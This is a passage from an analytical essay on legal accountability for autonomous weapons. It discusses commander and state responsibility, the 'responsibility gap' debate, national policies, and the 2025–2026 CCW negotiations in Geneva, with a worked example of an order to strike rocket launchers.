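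Both sides can use the fact that the weapon followed its instructions when it hit the truck. The prosecutor can argue that nothing malfunctioned and that the death was a predictable result of the commander's choices. If test reports gave the false-match rate and a recent patrol had counted 200 trucks, the commander can hardly call the strike a surprise. The defence can reply that the order named launchers, which is evidence that the commander did not want to hit trucks. The case therefore depends on what the commander had read and heard before launch. A commander who excluded the main road would have a stronger defence than one who ignored advice to exclude it.

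In the case of the surrendering crew, the commander meant to destroy the launcher and perhaps to kill its operators, which was lawful until they surrendered. Under the Rome Statute, killing combatants who have surrendered is a war crime only if the killer was aware of the facts that showed their surrender. A commander who set the weapon's limits two hours earlier was not aware of those facts. The commander's legal position changes if infantry report by radio that crews are surrendering and the commander leaves the weapon running despite being able to recall it.

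When the weapon leaves its area, the commander can point out that the order prohibited the strike. If it hit an enemy launcher, there was probably no war crime. If it hit civilians, a prosecution would be very difficult, according to Massingham and McKenzie, because the operator of a weapon that has "gone rogue" might not have been virtually certain of what would happen. Buchan and Tsagourias would also exclude command responsibility for a weapon that pursues a goal outside its framework of command. But a commander who knew that jamming regularly pushed the weapon over the boundary could not rely on the boundary as a defence.

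A weapon that follows its instructions thus makes a strike easier to attribute to the commander, but it doesn't make criminal intent easier to prove. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position, because investigators found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement.

### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty. SIPRI (2022) treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as separate frameworks. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each side in a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A 1907 Hague convention contains the same rule.

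The victims' side has to show that the armed forces broke a rule, for instance by failing to take feasible precautions, but it generally doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to harm civilians. Since soldiers launched the weapon as part of a military operation, its strikes count as the state's conduct even if no soldier intended the result. Otherwise, a state could avoid responsibility by automating its attacks.

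The order to attack launchers with 200 trucks in the area probably broke the rules on precautions and indiscriminate attacks. If so, the state would be responsible for the driver's death even if a criminal court acquitted the commander. But if the force had checked the area carefully and one truck arrived that nobody could have foreseen, there may have been no violation. In that case, the state would owe the driver's family nothing under this rule.

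Enforcement is another weakness. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity for military acts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran brought a case there over the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. No court had convicted anyone on the ship when the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

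### Is there a responsibility gap?

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that they create a responsibility gap, in which civilians die unlawfully and nobody is answerable. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* warns that this gap deprives victims of justice and weakens the law's power to deter.

Heller replies that the gap already exists. Human soldiers make honest mistakes and ordinary missiles malfunction, usually without anyone committing a crime. He argues that autonomous weapons raise a special concern only if they widen the gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

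Bo doubts that anyone can make this comparison. Armed forces publish little about how often humans choose the wrong target, and states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for machines. Human and machine errors also cause each other. In the launcher example, designers chose the profile, testers measured its error rate on empty ground, staff supplied an old traffic count and the commander signed the order. All four decisions contributed to the truck driver's death, though each may have been defensible.

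Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst can blame the commander for pressing for a low casualty estimate, while the commander blames the analyst's intelligence. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide failures in the whole system.

Heller is right that the Kunduz attack left a responsibility gap even though no autonomous weapon was involved. But his comparison of error rates leaves out errors that many weapons share, such as mistaking pipe trucks for launchers. These shared errors could make the gap larger in a particular campaign even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes on average.

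Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites research on air accidents which found that responsibility stayed with pilots as automated systems took over more of the flying. An operator with 12 seconds to assess a blurred image could similarly take the blame for a profile somebody else designed.

### Proposals to close the gap

The most modest proposal is to accept recklessness as a sufficient state of mind for more war crimes. Bo expects the law to move towards asking what risks a user could foresee and understand. A recklessness standard would cover Coco's general and the commander who knows about the 200 trucks. It would not cover commanders who avoided learning about the risk, unless courts treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

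A negligence standard would reach those commanders too. Coco suggests it could hold accountable people who design or deploy such systems without enough caution. One version, a new crime of negligent deployment, would weaken the incentive to remain ignorant, but it could also discourage commanders from using an autonomous weapon where it would be safer for civilians than artillery. Courts would have to compare the commander's choice with the available alternatives, not only with a perfect strike.

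Extending liability to designers would help only in some cases. Coco notes that people who assist a crime can be guilty even if they are far from the battlefield. However, there must be a crime to assist, and the ICC requires that they act for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who tested the profile poorly did not act for that purpose.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove a guilty state of mind. Coco reports Christine Carpenter's proposal to apply it to "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks, based on how great the danger is and whether reasonable care could remove it. A serious drawback of strict criminal liability is that a commander could go to prison despite taking every reasonable precaution. Scharf and Bazzy prefer to adapt existing doctrines. In addition to their proposal on digital subordinates, they propose liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways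 that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

Compensation without fault avoids that problem because it separates payment from punishment. Some legal scholars would make states liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons under a system of "war torts", modelled on the civil law of accidents. A broader scheme could also pay the families of people killed in strikes that broke no rule. The truck driver's family would then have to show that the weapon killed a civilian, but not what the commander knew.

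Payments would not satisfy everyone who wants a guilty person punished, and a rich state might treat them as a routine expense. But they would give the state a financial reason to find out why its weapons hit trucks instead of launchers, if an independent body counted the mistaken strikes. If the state's own forces decided which wrecks were launchers, the state could still save money by not checking them.

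## What do governments' rules require?

Prosecutions and compensation come after a wrong strike, but governments also make rules beforehand about which autonomous weapons their forces may acquire and how commanders may use them. So far these are mostly national policies, although states have spent more than a decade in Geneva trying to agree on common rules.

### The American directive

The American directive on autonomy in weapon systems, 3000.09, classifies weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous according to whether the weapon or a person selects the target. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

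The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have said in Geneva that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. In principle, the policy therefore allows orders that specify a type of target rather than individual targets.

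The main requirement is that senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice before any commander receives it, once before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they verify that the weapon can keep its engagements within the area and time the commander intends. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements, except the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

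Some weapons don't need this senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking objects such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

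The Phalanx gun fits the exemption for defending ships. A weapon like the Mini Harpy has a fully autonomous mode, so it would need approval even if a force planned to keep a human in the loop. The text that CNAS (2023) reproduces also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and unguided munitions from the directive, so a computer worm like Stuxnet would not need approval under it.

The department overhauled the directive in January 2023, and Sari still cited that version in 2026. The directive regulates weapons more than individual orders. Anyone who authorises or directs the use of an approved weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But the directive sets no maximum search area or time and doesn't prohibit any target type, including people.

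### Britain, Russia and China

The British government accepts that limits set in advance can count as control. In a 2022 policy statement on military AI, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or control through setting a system's operational parameters. The statement does not specify which contexts require supervision.

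Russia says that human control is important for compliance with the law but that each state should decide its specific forms and methods. Its delegate took this position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war causes.

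China has proposed a ban, but a very narrow one. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks describes an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon by five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns in ways that go beyond human expectations.

The launcher-hunting weapon lacks at least the last two, even if its radio link fails. Few weapons that a competent force would buy have all five.

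These statements are better evidence of what governments will accept in negotiations than of what their forces do. In Geneva, Russia endorsed human control two months after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, in which Ukrainian investigators believe a Russian drone chose its own target.

### The dispute over "identify"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" by 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on.

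Much of the argument was about which weapons the text should cover. One version covered weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, and another covered weapons that "identify, select and engage" them. Adding "identify" could create a loophole. A government could argue that its launcher-hunting weapon isn't covered because humans identified the targets when they wrote the launcher profile.

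The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that when delegations argued about the word that September, the ICRC worried that it could exclude many weapons. The word returned in December with a new clause, which Acheson (2026) describes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Under this clause, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. That closes most of the loophole, since the commander and designers set those parameters when an order specifies target types.

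In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argues for removing the word "identify" from the definition of an autonomous weapon, because humans and machines share the work of identifying targets and a definition cannot assign it to one or the other. He would define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets, with "select" understood to include identifying them.

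### How far does a "group of targets" stretch?

The June 2026 draft excluded weapons whose users had determined the "specific target or group of targets". The exclusion was meant for weapons such as a homing missile fired at a preselected ship. But a government might also count "all rocket launchers in this 10 km by 10 km area" as a group that its commander has determined. The definition would then leave out weapons used under an order that names only a target type and an area, along with most of the other weapons the talks were about.

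Nigeria supported adding "specific" before "group of targets", according to a United Nations transcript, and the final wording included it. On the last day of the talks, the chair read out an explanation of the term, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under that explanation, a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system itself determines which members of a class of targets to engage, the class is not a specific group and the weapon remains within the definition.

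The rocket-launcher order is therefore an order for an autonomous weapon, and the American rules draw much the same line between a specific target group and a type of target. The chair's explanation also helps with the earlier example of drones sent after a tank formation that has scattered. Drones that can tell those tanks from others of the same model may still be attacking the group that a human chose, but drones that would attack any tank of that model are selecting targets by class.

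Another proposal would have narrowed the exclusion by adding the words "and the moment of engagement". One delegation objected, arguing that a human who has determined the specific target has already made the critical judgment. On that view, a missile that waits an hour for a preselected ship to leave harbour does not select a target merely by timing its strike.

The chair also explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or the purpose it was designed for. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon instead refers to what the weapon is intended to engage. The Geneva approach makes it harder to escape the rules by relabelling a weapon, but it may also cover a weapon whose owner never uses its autonomous mode.

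### The limits in the December 2025 draft

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December, came closest to a list of what an order by type should contain. States should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting:

- the types of target
- the duration of the operation
- its geographical scope
- the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously.

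These are almost exactly the commander's limits in the rocket-launcher order. The group had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope in its 2023 report. But the draft gave no figures, so a week-long search of 10,000 square kilometres would also have a limited area and duration. Only the more general requirement that people can anticipate and control the effects could rule out such a search.

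Other measures in the draft dealt with what happens after launch. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, for instance through machine learning, without human intervention. States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall after its radio link fails would satisfy the measure if it switched itself off after two hours, even though it could strike several trucks before then.

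The draft also called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari says this could mean either that a human must answer for the assessment or that a human must carry out every part of it. He accepts only the first meaning because, in his analysis, a weapon that finds its own target always performs the last part of target verification.

Finally, the draft would have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC treats "military objects" as meaning objectives that are military by nature, which seldom become civilian between launch and strike. The draft's wording was looser, because a government could describe a civilian lorry carrying shells as a military object but could hardly call it military by nature. The July 2026 draft no longer contained the restriction.

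### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The experts began their last week of talks on 31 August with the July draft. According to the chair's account in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he revised the draft on 3 September and deleted a paragraph that would have told states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty to them, and the chair thought that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Switzerland called what remained a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against diluting it further.

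The group weakened it further the next day and adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. Austria also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

| Provision | In the drafts | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
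| Definition of an autonomous weapon | Identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention | Adopted, with capability as the test |
| Human judgement and control | Required for compliance with international law | Adopted, but tied to the law of armed conflict |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Included in December 2025 | Delegates' accounts leave this unclear |
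| Restriction to military objects | Included in December 2025, gone by July 2026 | No sign that it returned |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | Included in December 2025 | Missing, according to France |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Included in June and July 2026 | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included in December 2025 | Removed |

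The most important uncertainty for orders by type is which of the four limits remain in the report. The chair told the September preparatory meeting that the report still specifies how humans exercise control and includes "relevant measures". At the same meeting, Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Both statements could be true if the group kept a shorter list.

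The loss of the reliability requirement is clearer, and it is a weakness. A commander can't estimate how many trucks a weapon will hit without roughly knowing its false-match rate. The law of armed conflict still requires feasible precautions, but an explicit reliability requirement would have given commanders a stronger reason to ask for test results from places similar to the search area.

The adopted text also seems to allow humans to exercise control in advance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that, during the talks, the chair asked whether humans always need direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or can sometimes exercise control beforehand. Italy described the outcome as human judgement and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Turkey said for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control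 at every phase of use, and insisted that the text creates no new legal obligations.

The United States was pleased with the definition and with the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wanted more time to discuss how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. A government can therefore support this text without changing much about how its forces plan to use autonomous weapons.

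### The Red Cross's proposals and the objections to them

Before the final session, the ICRC urged governments to keep the July draft and proposed two additions. One would restore the restriction on targets by limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The other would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words also appear in the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

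The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of unlawful strikes, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may generally use lethal force only as a last resort, and a sensor profile of a person cannot establish that this condition is met.

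The ICRC's proposed ban depends on what triggers a weapon rather than on whom it kills. It would cover the drones that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, but not a weapon that recognises rocket launchers, even though destroying a launcher may kill its crew. This distinction is practical, because a ban on every weapon likely to kill people would also rule out attacks on tanks and warships. But it gives little protection to a crew surrendering beside their launcher.

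Governments that oppose new rules have mostly objected to new law in general. Russia considers existing law sufficient. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and wanted the experts to keep deliberating.

Existing law prohibits an order that is likely to destroy civilian trucks, which gives some support to the claim that existing law is sufficient. But governments disagree about how that law applies to weapons that find their own targets, including about when an attack begins. A rule against certain target profiles would be much easier to apply, because an inspector or lawyer could check a profile before anyone used the weapon.

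### The November 2026 Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its parties but far short of consensus. In the weeks before the Review Conference, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans.

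The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The word "protocol" in Schialer's plan would have pointed towards a treaty, because the CCW adds binding rules through protocols.

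Accounts differ on which states prevented a stronger result, though under a consensus rule any one of them could have done so alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Jurist names both Russia and the United States, which favoured voluntary norms. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA adds Israel in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

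The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That suggests support has grown since September, although the earlier figure of 76 used a stricter test than being "open to" negotiations. Under the consensus rule, the supporters still can't adopt a treaty over other states' objections. They could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel mines, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out of it. South Africa and South Korea, among others, have warned against splitting the talks.

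### The launcher order under each set of rules

Suppose a commander now gives the rocket-launcher order in its original form. The answers in the table are inferences from each text or policy.

| Rules | Is the order allowed? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| American directive | Yes, if officials have approved the weapon | Appropriate care and compliance with the law of war |
| British policy | Possibly | Human involvement that suits the context, which may take the form of limits set in advance |
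| Russian position | Yes, if existing law allows it | Human control in whatever form the state chooses |
| Chinese proposal | Not among the weapons to be banned | Existing law |
| December 2025 draft | Yes, if people can anticipate and control the effects | Limits on type, time, area and number, and a means of deactivation |
| September 2026 report | Yes, if it complies with the law of armed conflict | Human judgement and control, direct or indirect |
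| ICRC's additions | Neither addition prohibits it | A launcher is military by nature, and its profile does not represent people |

The order fails in the earlier example, where 200 civilian trucks are in the area, although it includes all four limits from the December draft and names a target type that even the ICRC would allow. The general duties to distinguish civilian objects and anticipate the weapon's effects require someone to know about the trucks, and a force could meet every specific limit without knowing about them.

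The rules differ more if the commander changes the target type. The ICRC's restriction would forbid an order to attack the pickup trucks that enemy fighters use, whereas the American directive would leave the decision to the reviewers and the commander, under the law of war. The ICRC's other addition would forbid an order to attack enemy soldiers. The directive would not forbid that order, but a weapon for that purpose would need senior approval.

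The weapon would also fall outside the definitions if the commander chose the targets first. If a reconnaissance drone found a battery of five launchers and the commander sent a weapon to attack those five, they would be a specific group under both the American directive and the chair's explanation in Geneva. But the weapon would have to recognise those particular launchers when it arrived. If the battery had moved and the weapon attacked the first launcher that fitted its target profile, the commander would in practice have specified only a type of target.
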